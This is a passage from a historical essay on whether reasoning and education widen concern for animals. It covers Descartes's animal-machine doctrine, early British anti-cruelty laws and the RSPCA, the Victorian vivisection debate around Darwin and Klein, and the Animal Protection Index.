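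Fontaine wrote between 1696 and 1700, decades after the events. Until 2001, readers had only an old edition based on an incomplete and error-filled manuscript. He was also loyal to Louis-Isaac Lemaistre de Sacy, a Port-Royal priest who disliked the new philosophy. His story may well be true, since people did perform such experiments, but it is a single hostile account and doesn't show how common they were.

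According to the blog post, writers on animal rights hardly ever mention another story in the same memoirs. The theologian Antoine Arnauld was arguing that animals are clocks when the Duke of Liancourt told him about two dogs that turned a roasting spit on alternate days. One of them hid when its turn came, so the servants fetched the other. It barked, signalled with its tail for them to follow, led them to the attic and attacked the hiding dog. The duke asked whether these were clocks, and Arnauld could only laugh. The duke thought his dogs understood whose turn it was, but he still had them turn the spit.

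The story about Malebranche comes from an even later source. As he and the writer Bernard de Fontenelle were entering a religious house in Paris, a dog came up to greet them. Malebranche hit her and, in the familiar version, told Fontenelle that she could not feel it. Harrison cites a book about Fontenelle that Nicolas Trublet published in 1761, 46 years after Malebranche died. Fontenelle lived from 1657 to 1757, according to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Fontenelle, Bernard Le Bouyer (or Bovier) De* (2008), so Trublet could have heard the story from him, but perhaps when Fontenelle was very old. The story also makes Fontenelle, Trublet's hero, look kinder than his rival Malebranche.

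People treated animals harshly long before Descartes. The physician Galen cut open living pigs in the second century, and William Harvey dissected live animals for his book on the circulation of the blood, published nine years before the *Discourse*. Harrison judges that most people who experimented on live animals did not seem to need Descartes's theory to justify their experiments.

Not everyone who accepted the theory became unkind to animals. The poet Louis Racine supported it enthusiastically and loved dogs. The English philosopher John Norris thought that reason favoured Descartes but still pleaded for kindness to animals, because reason can err "in the Dark". The doctrine probably gave some people a reason to dismiss their own pity or other people's, but there is little evidence that it increased cruelty overall.

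### Replies from equally able critics

Critics identified the doctrine's main weaknesses almost at once. In his objections to Descartes's *Meditations* (1641), the philosopher and astronomer Pierre Gassendi argued that animals reason less well than humans but do reason, so the difference is one of degree. He thought it unfair to demand human words from them while ignoring their own ways of communicating.

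Henry More admired Descartes so much that he called the other great investigators of nature pygmies beside him, yet he found Descartes's view of animals more repugnant than anything else in his philosophy. The two men agreed that if animals feel, they must have immortal souls. Descartes could not believe that animals have immortal souls, so he concluded that they do not feel. More was certain that they feel, so he was willing to accept that they have immortal souls, as Plato had. Both inferences are valid, so better logic could not have settled the dispute, since each man reasoned from the belief he found harder to give up.

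Some of the critics' arguments also depended on theology. In 1733 Voltaire argued that animals have the same sense organs as humans, and that God would have made these organs for no purpose if animals felt nothing. Descartes's followers could answer that a machine also needs eyes and ears to respond to its surroundings. Pierre Bayle, a French scholar and sceptic, objected in 1702 to the argument from God's justice. He assumed that animals are innocent and suffer, and warned that this endangered the principle that the innocent cannot suffer, along with the doctrine of original sin that rested on it. Strickland points out that this objection could not persuade anyone who denied that animals suffer.

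The dispute counts against any simple claim that intelligence leads people to care about animals, since very able people reached opposite conclusions. It also fits poorly with the view that intelligence serves the strong. Humans benefited from using animals, yet many people in the dispute argued against the doctrine that animals are machines, which was the most convenient belief available to them. Those who accepted the doctrine often had more to gain from it in theology or physics than in justifying eating animals.

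Singer could reply that public argument eventually exposes bad reasoning, and later reformers did insist that animals suffer. But this can take a long time. Racine was still putting the argument from God's justice into verse in 1728, 87 years after Gassendi published his objections.

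## Who founded organized animal protection in Britain

Most of the people who first organised to protect animals in Britain took it for granted that animals feel pain, and argued about what humans owe them. Between 1822 and 1835 they obtained two national laws and founded a society to enforce them. Some of the founders were learned men, but so were some of their opponents. The women who did much of the later work could not take a degree at any British university.

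### From Puritan bans to Bentham's footnote

Puritans, strict Protestants of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, attacked blood sports long before the first modern bills. In 1583 the pamphleteer Philip Stubbes, who shared many of their views, asked how a Christian could enjoy watching one poor beast tear another. Others objected more to the gambling, drinking and Sabbath-breaking that went with the sport. Oliver Cromwell's government banned cockfighting in 1654, but the ban lapsed when the monarchy returned. According to *Animals and Pets*, an encyclopedia article, some gentry and rural poor still argued in the nineteenth century that traditional recreations were none of the reformers' business.

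The historian Thomas Macaulay joked that Puritans hated bear-baiting because it pleased the spectators, not because it hurt the bear. The joke is unfair to Stubbes, but historians have also doubted whether the later reformers were motivated by concern for animals.

In 1772 the clergyman James Granger preached against cruelty to animals in Oxfordshire. He reported that the sermon disgusted two congregations, and that people took his mention of dogs and horses as a sign of insanity. Four years later another clergyman, Humphry Primatt, published *The Duty of Mercy and the Sin of Cruelty to Brute Animals*. Primatt argued that pain is pain whoever suffers it. He wrote that a white man's colour gives him no right to enslave a black man, and that a man's shape likewise gives him no right to torment a beast. He thought cruelty to animals was worse than cruelty to people in one respect, because God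 could make up for a person's suffering in the next life but an animal had only this one. Malebranche had also reasoned from God's justice, but concluded that animals do not suffer.

Toogood cut Primatt's book down to about 15 pages in *The country clergyman's Shrovetide gift to his parishioners*, which had reached a third edition by 1792. Shrovetide was the traditional season for throwing sticks at tethered cockerels.

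Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, reached a similar conclusion without scripture. In a footnote to *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he rejected speech and reason, the two abilities Descartes had relied on, as tests of which beings the law should protect. He pointed out that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby, and thought the question that mattered was "Can they suffer?" In the same footnote he accepted eating animals, arguing that a butcher usually kills more quickly than nature does and that animals do not dread their deaths long in advance. Most early reformers likewise opposed hurting animals but not killing them for food.

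### A learned opponent

In 1800 Sir William Pulteney proposed a ban on bull-baiting, in which dogs attacked a tethered bull. According to The Independent, George Canning, a future prime minister, spoke against the ban, and it narrowly failed. Another bill failed in 1802. In 1809 Lord Erskine, a former Lord Chancellor, proposed a broader law against wanton and malicious cruelty to horses and other working animals.

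Its most formidable critic was William Windham, a former Secretary at War who had studied at Oxford and was a close friend of Samuel Johnson. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, reports his speech at length. Windham accepted a duty to reduce suffering throughout animal life, but he argued that the law could not enforce it, just as it could not enforce charity or gratitude, because nobody could define how much was due. He said a law against cruelty would make people "live by an unknown rule", and that magistrates would apply it to the poor.

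In one of Windham's examples, a rich traveller threatens to pay nothing unless he reaches the next inn in time for dinner, so the post boy whips the horses. The bill would punish the boy but not the traveller. Windham also attacked the bill for sparing hunting. He imagined a newspaper with carters' prison sentences in one column and, in another, a celebratory account of a ten-hour fox chase in which three horses died.

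Singer expects this kind of appeal to consistency to widen concern, but Windham used it to defeat a law. He showed that members of Parliament who condemned a carter for whipping his horse had no good reason to spare fox hunters. But he said he would lament the end of hunting, so he resolved the inconsistency by arguing that the law should punish neither.

Sir Samuel Romilly, a law reformer, answered that courts already decided whether a master had treated an apprentice cruelly, and could decide the same about the treatment of a horse. He described a man tried in 1798 for beating a horse and almost tearing out its tongue. The horse died, but the court acquitted the man because the law required proof of malice towards the owner. The Commons voted 40 to 27 to examine the bill in detail. By the end of the sitting no more than 18 members were present, and the bill never became law.

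Learning did not separate the two sides. Davies Giddy, who also opposed the bill, later became president of the Royal Society, Britain's leading scientific academy. One of Windham's critics, Robert Bloomfield, was a shoemaker and former farm boy who had become a popular poet. After an earlier debate on bull-baiting, he complained in *Letter 88* that a "Mr. W", presumably Windham, seemed to doubt whether poor people should use their minds at all.

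### Martin's Act and the new society

Richard Martin, an Irish landowner and MP for Galway, finally got a law against animal cruelty through Parliament in 1822. A contemporary newspaper said he was not very learned but could win over the Commons by making MPs laugh. His Act made it a crime to "wantonly and cruelly beat, abuse or ill treat" horses, cattle, sheep and similar animals, with a fine of up to £5 or three months in prison. Anderson (2016) writes in *The Origins and Efficacy of Private Enforcement of Animal Cruelty Law* that it is generally recognised as the first national law aimed at animal cruelty, though Ireland and the Massachusetts Bay Colony had passed earlier measures.

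Britain had no organised police force in 1822, and animals could not bring cases themselves, so the Act let anyone bring one. Martin patrolled the streets himself. Within a month he had brought two men to court for whipping horses at London's Smithfield market. They said they had wanted the horses to look lively for buyers, and the magistrate fined them 20 shillings each.

On 16 June 1824, 22 men met at a London coffee house and founded the Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, which became the RSPCA when Queen Victoria granted it the title "Royal" in 1840. RSPCA (1972), a short history by the society, reprints the minutes of the meeting. The men set up one committee to publish sermons and tracts, and another to inspect markets, slaughterhouses and the conduct of coachmen.

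In 1827 the Chief Justice overturned a man's conviction for bull-baiting because Martin's Act did not protect bulls. A new Act in 1835 covered bulls and dogs, banned bull-baiting and dog-fighting, and required people who confined animals to feed them.

### Who the members were

The society's founder, Arthur Broome, was an Anglican clergyman with an Oxford degree. He gave up his parish to work for it unpaid and went to prison in 1826 for its debts. Several others at the first meeting, including William Wilberforce and Thomas Fowell Buxton, were evangelical Protestants, who emphasised the Bible, personal conversion and good works. Wilberforce and Buxton also campaigned against slavery.

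Animals Matter to God's *Reverend Arthur Broome Founder of RSPCA (Part One)* (2012) singles out Lewis Gompertz, a Jewish inventor, as an exception among the founders. He was also unusual in refusing to eat meat or to ride in a coach, because of what the horses suffered. Davis (2012), in *World Veganism*, describes Gompertz's *Moral Inquiries*, published in the year of the society's founding, as an early case for animal rights that began by objecting to killing or harming any animal. Gompertz succeeded Broome as secretary and helped rescue the society's finances. He resigned in 1832, ostensibly because the society insisted on Christian principles, and started a rival group.

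Quakers, members of a Protestant group known for pacifism and opposition to slavery, were also prominent. One of them, the MP Joseph Pease, took the 1835 Act through the Commons. Because Pease was a Quaker and Gompertz was a Jew, neither could then have taken a degree at Oxford or Cambridge.

Elves (2013), in *Gendering Compassion*, used the society's minutes and reports to study its supporters. She inferred donors' class from their titles and the size of their gifts, and estimated that in 1832 the middle class and lesser gentry made up 76% of donors and gave 85% of the money. The usual subscription was a guinea (£1.05), which few labourers could have spared. Aristocrats supplied most of the top officers and much of the prestige, especially after the future Queen Victoria became a patron in 1835.

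Women raised money, distributed tracts, reported cruelty and testified in court, but the society did not at first welcome them onto its main committee. Before 1840 it received £1,940 from eight women's wills and £485 10s from five men's. According to Anderson, women left 470 of the 739 legacies it received in the nineteenth century. The society credited the novelist Ann Radcliffe with a bequest that saved it in 1826. Elves points out that she died more than a year before the society was founded, and that her husband made the gift.

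The society's records suggest that women were more committed than men, although men had far more access to formal education. This is the opposite of what we would expect if formal education were the main source of concern for animals. The women who joined were not typical of women at the time, since they could read and often had money and free time, but they had not learned their concern for animals at university.

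### Whom the society prosecuted

Between 1838 and 1841 the society prosecuted 243 people. It recorded the occupations of 159, and 158 of those were working-class. Many drove cabs, carts or livestock. Anderson explains that this was partly because working men handled animals far more often than gentlemen did, and usually in public. Inspectors had no right to enter private property, so they could seldom see what happened in mines or, later, in laboratories. If only one in a hundred people driving animals through the streets was a gentleman, even impartial inspectors would have produced a similar list.

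Enforcing the law could be dangerous. In 1838 an inspector, James Piper, died after cockfighters attacked him and his colleagues at Hanworth, near London. At Stamford in Lincolnshire, crowds chased a bull through the streets every November, and stopping them that year took a troop of cavalry and a dozen London policemen.

The society did sometimes prosecute the rich. In 1863 it took the Marquess of Hastings to court for promoting cockfights at his country house. Ritvo says in *For better or worse?* that such cases could embarrass the society but gave it an answer to critics who accused it of class bias.

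### Why fox hunting remained legal

These laws protected domestic animals but not wild ones such as foxes. Supporters of Erskine's bill had argued that wild animals were not under human protection, and that without hunting they would die painfully anyway or overrun the country. Windham replied that hunters preserved foxes in order to kill them. He added that if people did nothing for an animal's good, they had even more reason not to harm it.

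Reformers also argued that baiting corrupted the people who watched it. In an 1823 debate recorded in Hansard, the MP William Smith said that it encouraged "a brutal ferocity" among the lower classes, and he rejected the comparison with the sports of the rich. In Hansard's *Cruelty to Animals Bill*, an opponent of a later bill asked whether a bear facing one or two dogs suffered more than a stag chased by ten or twenty pairs of hounds, and added that the king kept staghounds. Reformers probably could not have answered him by appealing only to the animals' pain.

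Politics is a better explanation. Windham called the Commons "a house of hunters and shooters", and its members were unlikely to ban their own pastimes. The society also depended on people who hunted. Queen Victoria, who supported it, was also patron of meets that hunted tame deer. Lawmakers therefore acted first where they had least to give up, as we would expect if intelligence serves the strong.

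### How historians explain the movement

Macaulay thought the English had become "not only a wiser, but also a kinder people", but historians have been less willing to assume that wisdom and kindness go together.

Keith Thomas, in *Man and the Natural World* (1983), linked the change partly to town life and partly to new knowledge. Prosperous townspeople had less to do with farming, and many kept pets. Naturalists had begun to classify animals by their anatomy rather than their usefulness, which made it harder to believe that animals existed only for human benefit. Of the main explanations, this one gives learning the largest role. It fits the society's middle-class donors and its early concentration on London. However, Martin came from rural Galway, and the tracts that prepared the way owed much to country clergymen. People in towns also saw drovers beat cattle through crowded streets to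 Smithfield every week, and they could object to this without knowing anything about anatomy.

Brian Harrison and Harriet Ritvo put more emphasis on class. The movement began in years of unrest. In 1819 cavalry had charged a crowd calling for political reform in Manchester and killed at least 11 people. Bull-baiting also drew large, rowdy crowds. The chairman of the society's first meeting said he hoped to make the lower orders "think and act like those of a superior class". If social discipline was the main aim, educated people were using their concern for animals at least partly to justify controlling the poor.

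The historian Diana Donald thinks this underrates the campaigners' sympathy. Fernandez (2023) reviews her case in *Genuine Concern for Animals in England's Nineteenth-Century Animal Protection Movement*. John Stuart Mill, for example, believed that campaigners cared mainly about the animals and talked about public morals to persuade sceptics. Some of the women's projects also support Donald's view. One ladies' association suggested that butchers slide sheep down a board onto a bag of straw instead of throwing them onto a stone cellar floor, and a newspaper ridiculed the idea. Other women bought worn-out horses on London's streets. Neither project would have done much to control an unruly crowd. But even sincere sympathy can be selective, so Donald's evidence doesn't contradict what the prosecutions show about class.

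Li emphasises religion and literature in *The animal cause and its greater traditions*. She argues that most early campaigners believed a benevolent God had given humans power over animals and expected them to use it kindly. This explains who joined better than it explains when they joined, since Christians had read the same scriptures for centuries. The eighteenth-century evangelical revival helps explain the timing, as does the culture of "sensibility", a fashion for strong sympathy in which poets such as William Cowper and William Blake wrote about the suffering of animals. But Bentham and Gompertz reached similar conclusions without Christianity, and many readers who wept over such poems continued to hunt.

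According to Li, education helped spread the message because people had to read the tracts and poems, but the message appealed to faith and feeling. The earlier model treats concern as *S* × *K*, where *S* is how much people mind suffering and *K* is their grasp that animals suffer. Preachers and poets were trying to raise *S*, whereas natural history would mainly have raised *K*.

These explanations don't imply that animals were better off overall. Fernandez reports that Donald found some Victorians feared cruelty was growing along with Britain's wealth. Hunting and racing expanded as people became richer, and commercial competition pushed owners to work their horses harder.

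### Ashoka and the Jains

Windham told the Commons that no country had ever made laws about the treatment of animals except to protect human interests. He was wrong, because laws protecting animals for their own sake had existed about two thousand years earlier. He could not have known this, since European scholars did not decipher the evidence until the 1830s.

In the third century BCE, Ashoka ruled most of the Indian subcontinent. He was a Buddhist who publicly regretted the deaths caused by his conquest of Kalinga, on the east coast, and he had edicts carved on rocks and pillars across his empire. In one, he says many thousands of animals were once killed each day for his kitchens, but now only two peacocks and a deer are killed, and not always the deer. In another, he says he has replaced royal hunting trips with religious tours. A later edict protects a long list of animals, including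 parrots, bats and turtles, and forbids killing goats, sheep and pigs that are pregnant or nursing.

Ashoka gave up hunting, a royal sport that British reformers left alone. But his edicts are his own account of his reign, and they don't show how many of his subjects obeyed. He wrote that persuasion had achieved more than prohibition, which is close to what Windham believed.

The Jains, followers of an Indian religion at least as old as Buddhism, go further. Their monks and nuns sweep insects from their path, lay Jains are traditionally vegetarian, and Jain communities have long run shelters for old and injured animals. The *Acaranga Sutra*, one of their oldest scriptures, contains an argument that resembles Singer's. Jains are to ask rival teachers whether they find pain pleasant or unpleasant. Once the teachers admit that it is unpleasant, the Jains reply that it is unpleasant to every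 other living being too. But Jains also believe that violence harms the soul of whoever commits it, so they may spare an insect partly for their own sake.

Neither Ashoka nor the early Jains had factories or modern science, so wide concern for animals requires neither. Town life is harder to rule out as a requirement, since ancient India had large cities and many Jains were merchants. These cases also do little to weaken Singer's claim that argument widens concern, because Jain and Buddhist teachers debated ethics with their rivals. But brilliant thinkers debated ethics in many other ancient societies too, and few rulers there protected animals such as bats.

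## How Victorian scientists defended experiments on live animals

Britain mostly enforced its early animal protection laws against working men who drove horses and cattle. In the 1870s reformers targeted vivisection, or experiments on live animals, often by surgery, and most of the country's leading scientists resisted them. Charles Darwin defended the practice, although he hated cruelty and had argued that human and animal minds are closely related. If reasoning widens concern, he is one of the last people we would expect to defend vivisection.

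### A textbook, two dogs and a petition

Physiology, the study of how living bodies work, was much less established in Britain than in France or Germany. John Burdon-Sanderson, one of its leaders, thought only about fifteen people in the country did physiological experiments. In 1873 he, Emanuel Klein, Michael Foster and Thomas Lauder Brunton published the *Handbook for the Physiological Laboratory*, a beginner's guide to a wide range of operations on live animals. Doctors had been giving patients ether and chloroform for more than twenty years, but the book included no instruction to use them on animals.

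Burdon-Sanderson later said that the authors had treated the use of anaesthetics as "a thing taken for granted" because physiologists used them whenever they could. Hamilton, in *On the Cruelty to Animals Act, 15 August 1876*, notes that in 1871 the British Association for the Advancement of Science had discussed a code for experiments whose first rule was also to use anaesthetics whenever possible. But beginners are the readers least likely to know that experts follow this rule.

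In August 1874 the French scientist Eugene Magnan injected two dogs with alcohol and absinthe at a meeting of the British Medical Association in Norwich. Doctors in the audience disrupted the demonstration, and the president of the Royal College of Surgeons in Ireland cut a dog's restraints. The RSPCA prosecuted the doctors it held responsible. The magistrates acquitted them but refused to reimburse their costs.

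Frances Power Cobbe, a writer and women's rights campaigner, then petitioned the RSPCA to seek a law restricting vivisection. More than 600 people signed, including the poets Tennyson and Browning, the classical scholar Benjamin Jowett and the Lord Chief Justice. Cobbe accused physiologists of experimenting partly to win scientific fame. When the RSPCA proved too cautious for her, she helped form a separate group, the Victoria Street Society.

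Darwin refused to sign Cobbe's petition. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Darwin and vivisection*, he feared that a Parliament ignorant of science would halt physiology, so he worked with Burdon-Sanderson and the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley on a rival bill. Cobbe's bill provided for laboratory inspections, while the scientists' bill required licences only for painful experiments. David Feller argues in *Dog fight* that the scientists' bill protected animals better in many ways. But some of its strictness was accidental, because late changes to the wording would have banned teaching demonstrations even on unconscious animals. Darwin pointed out the mistake to the inquiry that followed.

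### What Klein told the Royal Commission

Neither bill passed. The government instead appointed a Royal Commission, a formal inquiry that questioned 53 witnesses in 1875. Its members included Huxley and Richard Holt Hutton, a magazine editor who wanted strict limits on vivisection.

Klein told the Commission that he had "no regard at all" for the animals' suffering. He used anaesthetics only for convenience, to avoid scratches and noise, and he thought a good experimenter should give his whole attention to the experiment. Huxley privately called him "an unmitigated cynical brute". The historian Richard French, in *Antivivisection and Medical Science in Victorian Society* (1975), concluded that without Klein's testimony, several commissioners would not have recommended any law. Holmes and Friese (2020), in *Making the anaesthetised animal into a boundary object*, think Huxley's letters support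 French's conclusion.

Klein was an Austrian Jew, and prejudice shaped his reputation as a monster. He may also have misjudged what the commissioners expected to hear. But his answers were probably not just careless wording. In January 1875, months before Klein testified, Darwin wrote to his daughter that Klein did not always anaesthetise frogs when he could, which Darwin called "atrocious". Klein's answers also undermined Burdon-Sanderson's explanation of the *Handbook*, since Klein was one of its four authors and clearly did not take anaesthetics for granted.

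### The case for experiments and the replies to it

Huxley asked Darwin to testify, partly to repair the damage. In his evidence, reproduced in the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Vivisection*, Darwin said that physiology could progress only through experiments on living animals and would eventually bring mankind "the highest benefits". In 1875 this was largely a forecast, and Hamilton says that many doctors doubted the medical value of experiments. Holmes and Friese (2023), in *Figuring the 'cynical scientist' in British animal science*, say that by the First World War advances such as diphtheria antitoxin had made the public more accepting of animal experiments.

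Darwin also believed that scientists could do nearly all experiments on unconscious animals. George Hoggan, a doctor who had spent four months in a Paris laboratory, replied that experimenters there relied little on anaesthetics, which he thought did more to calm the public than to spare the animals. Many physiologists used curare, a poison that paralyses an animal but may leave it fully conscious, and they disagreed about whether it stopped pain. A writer in The Spectator in 1881 quoted the Queen's surgeon, Sir William Fergusson, who had told the Commission that the suffering was "protracted in a very shocking manner". According to the surgeon George Humphry, even effective anaesthetics led to more animal deaths, because they made physiologists less reluctant to experiment.

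Defenders accused their critics of inconsistency. An early draft of the scientists' petition listed the pain and death that people caused animals for food, clothing, transport and sport. Darwin told the Commission he could understand why a Hindu who opposed slaughter would object to experiments on unconscious animals, but not why an English person would. This is a good argument against meat-eaters who opposed painless experiments, but a much weaker one against those who opposed painful ones, because someone can accept quick slaughter, as Bentham did, and still reject hours of pain. Hunting and trapping were harder for the critics to excuse. Emma Darwin, who sympathised with Cobbe, asked in a newspaper letter why people worried about operations under anaesthetic when gamekeepers set steel traps every night.

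In an 1881 speech defending the experiments, John Simon, formerly the government's chief medical officer, said that he thought of hurting an animal "with true compunction" but judged the act by its purpose. If it could help to cure disease in animals or people, he would not hold back, just as he would not have hesitated to operate on a screaming child before chloroform existed. His comparison leaves out the fact that the surgeon hurts the child for the child's own good, whereas the laboratory animal suffers for others.

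Some opponents rejected any such calculation. George Jesse, who founded a society to abolish vivisection, said that even the good of humanity was no excuse. Hutton wanted to exempt dogs and cats because people had trained them to trust humans, which he thought made experimenting on them treachery. Cobbe wrote that science said aloud "I don't know" and muttered "I don't care", and she feared it was teaching people not to care.

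Besides arguing about animals, both sides disparaged their opponents. Cobbe complained that most doctors were now the sons of tradesmen and lesser professionals, and Simon dismissed some opponents as "mere screamers". Medical men often blamed the agitation on the supposedly undisciplined emotions of women, whom they had largely kept out of their profession.

### How the licences worked

In May 1876 the government proposed a bill to ban all painful experiments on dogs and cats. Doctors and scientists lobbied against it, and in August Parliament passed a weaker version, the *Cruelty to Animals Act 1876*. It was the first law anywhere to regulate experiments on animals. The Irish Statute Book has the full text.

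Anyone who wanted to do a painful experiment on a vertebrate needed a licence from the Home Secretary. The president of a leading scientific or medical body had to sign the application, and so did a professor of a medical subject, unless the applicant was one. The licence holder had to be seeking new knowledge and keep the animal under anaesthetic throughout, and curare did not count as an anaesthetic. If the animal was seriously injured or likely to wake in pain, he had to kill it before it woke.

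To depart from these rules, a scientist needed a certificate signed by the same kinds of people. One kind let him work without anaesthetic if anaesthetic would defeat the purpose of the experiment. Others let him keep the animal alive afterwards, operate in front of students or test an earlier discovery. If he wanted to use a dog or cat without anaesthetic, the certificate also had to include the reason no other kind of animal would do. The Home Secretary could cancel a certificate, and inspectors visited registered laboratories, but at first the whole country had only three inspectors. Nobody could prosecute a licence holder without the Home Secretary's written consent.

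The Act required scientists to justify the pain they caused, but other scientists vouched for the justification. New physiological knowledge was reason enough for an experiment, even without a medical purpose.

### Ferrier's prosecution and the scientists' response

At an international medical congress in London in August 1881, the Scottish neurologist David Ferrier argued that particular parts of the brain control particular functions. The German physiologist Friedrich Goltz disagreed, and showed a dog that behaved almost normally after losing large parts of its brain's surface. Ferrier showed two monkeys with more limited brain damage. *Recent Results of Experiments upon the Brains of Animals*, a contemporary account, reports that one was paralysed on its right side and the other ignored percussion caps going off near its head. The French neurologist Jean-Martin Charcot said that the monkeys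 were like his patients.

The Victoria Street Society prosecuted Ferrier under the 1876 Act, but the court dismissed the case because his colleague Gerald Yeo had done the operations under his own licence. French thought the trial gave the society useful publicity. The historian Rob Boddice, in the chapter *Darwin's Compromise* of his book *Humane Professions*, thinks it mainly helped the scientists, who began to ask which of them would be prosecuted next.

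In 1882 scientists founded the Association for the Advancement of Medicine by Research. Darwin, who had come to regret the 1876 Act, pledged £100 and died the day before its first meeting. By early 1883 the Home Secretary had confidentially agreed to consider only applications that the association recommended. Members were allowed to take part in decisions on their own applications.

In 1886, a government inspector reported that proposed experiments on dogs would probably cause more suffering than any use could justify. The association supported them anyway, and the Home Secretary granted the licence. He did sometimes refuse requests, including one from Yeo and a colleague to experiment on cats or dogs without anaesthetic. Holmes and Friese also cite the historian Shira Shmuely, who argues that the association helped inspectors keep experiments within the law. But Boddice describes enormous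 growth in animal experiments before the First World War. Hansard records that Klein himself received a licence in 1884, with a certificate to experiment without anaesthetics.

The dispute revived in 1903, when Louise Lind-af-Hageby and Leisa Schartau published a book about experiments on live animals. Lind-af-Hageby, a Swedish campaigner, had studied at the London School of Medicine for Women to challenge experimenters on scientific grounds. The book alleged that William Bayliss of University College London had operated during a lecture on a dog with an unhealed wound from an earlier experiment, which would have broken the law, and that he and his students had joked during the lecture. After a libel trial, the women had to withdraw the chapter about the joking. Their supporters put up a statue of the dog in Battersea in 1906, medical students rioted against it, and the council removed it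 in 1910. Lind-af-Hageby opposed vivisection before she enrolled and still opposed it after her training, so her case is not evidence that medical training creates concern for animals.

### Who was indifferent and who accepted a trade-off

Someone can care about an animal's pain and still decide to cause it. Let *B* be the expected benefit of an experiment, *P* the animal's pain and *w* the weight the experimenter gives that pain. He goes ahead if

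*B* > *w* × *P*.

If *B* is 100 and *P* is 10, a scientist with a *w* of 0.5 goes ahead, and so does one with a *w* of zero. We can therefore learn little about a scientist's concern from his support for the experiment. We can learn more if he could prevent the pain with an anaesthetic that puts him to trouble worth 1. The scientist with a *w* of 0.5 uses it, because *w* × *P* is 5, which is more than 1. The one with a *w* of zero uses it only if he has a selfish reason, such as avoiding being scratched by the animal.

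By this test Klein was indifferent, at least while he worked, but Darwin was not. Darwin told the Commission that causing avoidable pain deserved "detestation and abhorrence". As a magistrate he had acted to protect farmers' working animals, and he and Emma had campaigned against steel traps. He never experimented on live animals, so he did not have to choose between an animal's comfort and his results.

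In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin wrote of a dog that licked the hand of the man cutting it open, and said the man must have felt lifelong remorse unless he had a heart of stone. In the 1874 edition he added another exception, "unless the operation was fully justified by an increase of our knowledge". Darwin's critics suspected that his friends had persuaded him to accept vivisection, and *Vivisection*, an 1888 article on the Darwin Online website, suggests that physiologists had converted him. Boddice thinks Darwin had not changed his mind but had seen that opponents of vivisection could use the passage. A letter from March 1871 supports Boddice. In it, Darwin wrote that vivisection made him "sick with horror", but that it was justifiable for real physiological research and not for mere curiosity.

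Simon also seems to have accepted a trade-off, since he admitted that experiments had a moral drawback and told the Commission not to underrate the loss of animals' lives. The Oxford medical professor Henry Acland went further, saying that needlessly killing any animal, however lowly, would hurt his conscience even if the animal felt no pain.

Huxley's motives were more mixed. He supported legislation both as a matter of justice and as a way of "taking the wind out of the enemy's sails". During the hearings he backed a witness who claimed that lower animals do not feel pain as humans do, a convenient belief for a defender of experiments, though it might have been sincere. Burdon-Sanderson opposed regulation and was delighted when the attempted compromise collapsed, but Simon said he knew no kinder person. Burdon-Sanderson's opposition therefore shows a dislike of outside control rather than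 indifference to animals. The evidence against Ferrier is thin. The RSPCA's secretary testified that Ferrier had joked about the stupidity of animals that seemed to be in intense pain, but Ferrier said he treated his animals humanely.

### Whether Darwin's position counts against Singer

As in the dispute over Descartes's doctrine, educated people stood on both sides. This time, profession seems to have divided them more than education did. Poets, clergymen and judges could oppose vivisection without giving up their work, whereas physiologists could not. But some doctors, such as Hoggan, joined the critics.

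Darwin is a harder case for Singer, because he saw the kinship between humans and animals more clearly than almost anyone. But that kinship supports arguments both for and against animal experiments. The more a monkey's brain resembles a human's, the more a doctor can learn from damaging it, and the more likely the monkey is to suffer as a human would. Charcot's remark about his patients was a reason both to value Ferrier's research and to worry about the monkeys.

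Singer's principle that similar pain counts equally, whoever feels it, allows some trade-offs. But Simon said he valued cures "above all" for the human race, and he presented controlled experiments on animals as the alternative to learning from accidents that made people suffer. He did not ask whether he would accept the same experiments on humans who could suffer no more than the animals. So Simon and Darwin cared about animals, but not with the equal concern that Singer expects reasoning to produce eventually.

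Singer's argument also depends on people having to justify themselves to others. In 1875 scientists had to answer questions from lay commissioners, and after that few of them would publicly defend causing avoidable pain. After 1882 they applied for licences through an association of their colleagues, while doctors who openly opposed vivisection risked their careers. Permission became much easier to get, although the law had not changed.

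## Whether richer and more educated countries treat animals better

Since Britain passed its early animal protection laws, most countries in Europe and North America, and some elsewhere, have adopted their own, so researchers can compare the laws of richer and more educated countries with those of others. Richer countries tend to have stricter laws, although democracy and organised campaigning predict strict laws better than income does. People in rich countries also eat much more meat, and industrial farming has grown along with the number of laws.

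### How World Animal Protection grades countries

Most comparisons rely on the Animal Protection Index, which the charity World Animal Protection published in 2014 and again in 2020. According to the charity's *Methodology* (2020), the index covers 50 countries chosen from the largest producers of meat, milk and eggs. Each country gets a grade from A to G on each of ten indicators, and an overall grade. The indicators include whether the law recognises that animals are sentient, whether it bans cruelty, and how it protects animals on farms and in zoos, homes, circuses, laboratories and the wild.

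To earn an A, a country must meet strict standards for farm animals. It must ban all cages for hens or set a date for ending them. It must also ban sow stalls, farrowing crates (narrow pens in which sows give birth and nurse) and animal transport lasting more than eight hours. Slaughterhouses must have cameras and stun every animal, with no religious exemptions.

Ranking countries by animal welfare in 2020 gives a very different order from ranking them by wealth or schooling. No country earned an overall A. Sweden and the United Kingdom scored highest, according to Canadian Manufacturing's *Canada flunks on animal welfare*, while Canada and the United States got a D, the same as Tanzania and Peru. World Animal Protection's *United States Given D Grade in New Animal Protection Ranking* (2020) placed the United States below Mexico and India.

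The grades are judgments about law and policy, not measurements of how animals live. An overall grade combines rules about circuses, which affect few animals, with rules about farms, which affect billions. World Animal Protection's *About the Animal Protection Index (API)* says the charity uses the index to support its lobbying.

Changes in grades between the two editions are hard to interpret. New Zealand fell from an A to a C. Scoop's *Damning New Animal Protection Report Downgrades New Zealand’s Ranking* lists the charity's reasons, including that the country's welfare codes are not legally binding and that the ministry responsible puts economics first. But the charity had also removed four indicators and marked more strictly, so New Zealand's grade could have fallen without any change in its laws.

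Most importantly, the grades leave out how well officials enforce the law. In the United Kingdom, one of the two top-scoring countries, officials inspected only 2.2% of farms in 2024, according to the Animal Law Foundation, a legal campaign group (Webb 2025, *Report demands animal law enforcement reform*). At that rate, the average farm would go about 45 years between inspections. Only 54% of complaints to councils led to an inspection, and officials took no action on 56% of the breaches they identified. Edie Bowles, writing in the Law Gazette about the same data, adds that more than a quarter of inspections found breaches and that 2.2% of confirmed breaches on farms led to a prosecution. Many inspections follow complaints, so the share of all farms that break the law may be lower than a quarter.

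### What predicts stricter laws

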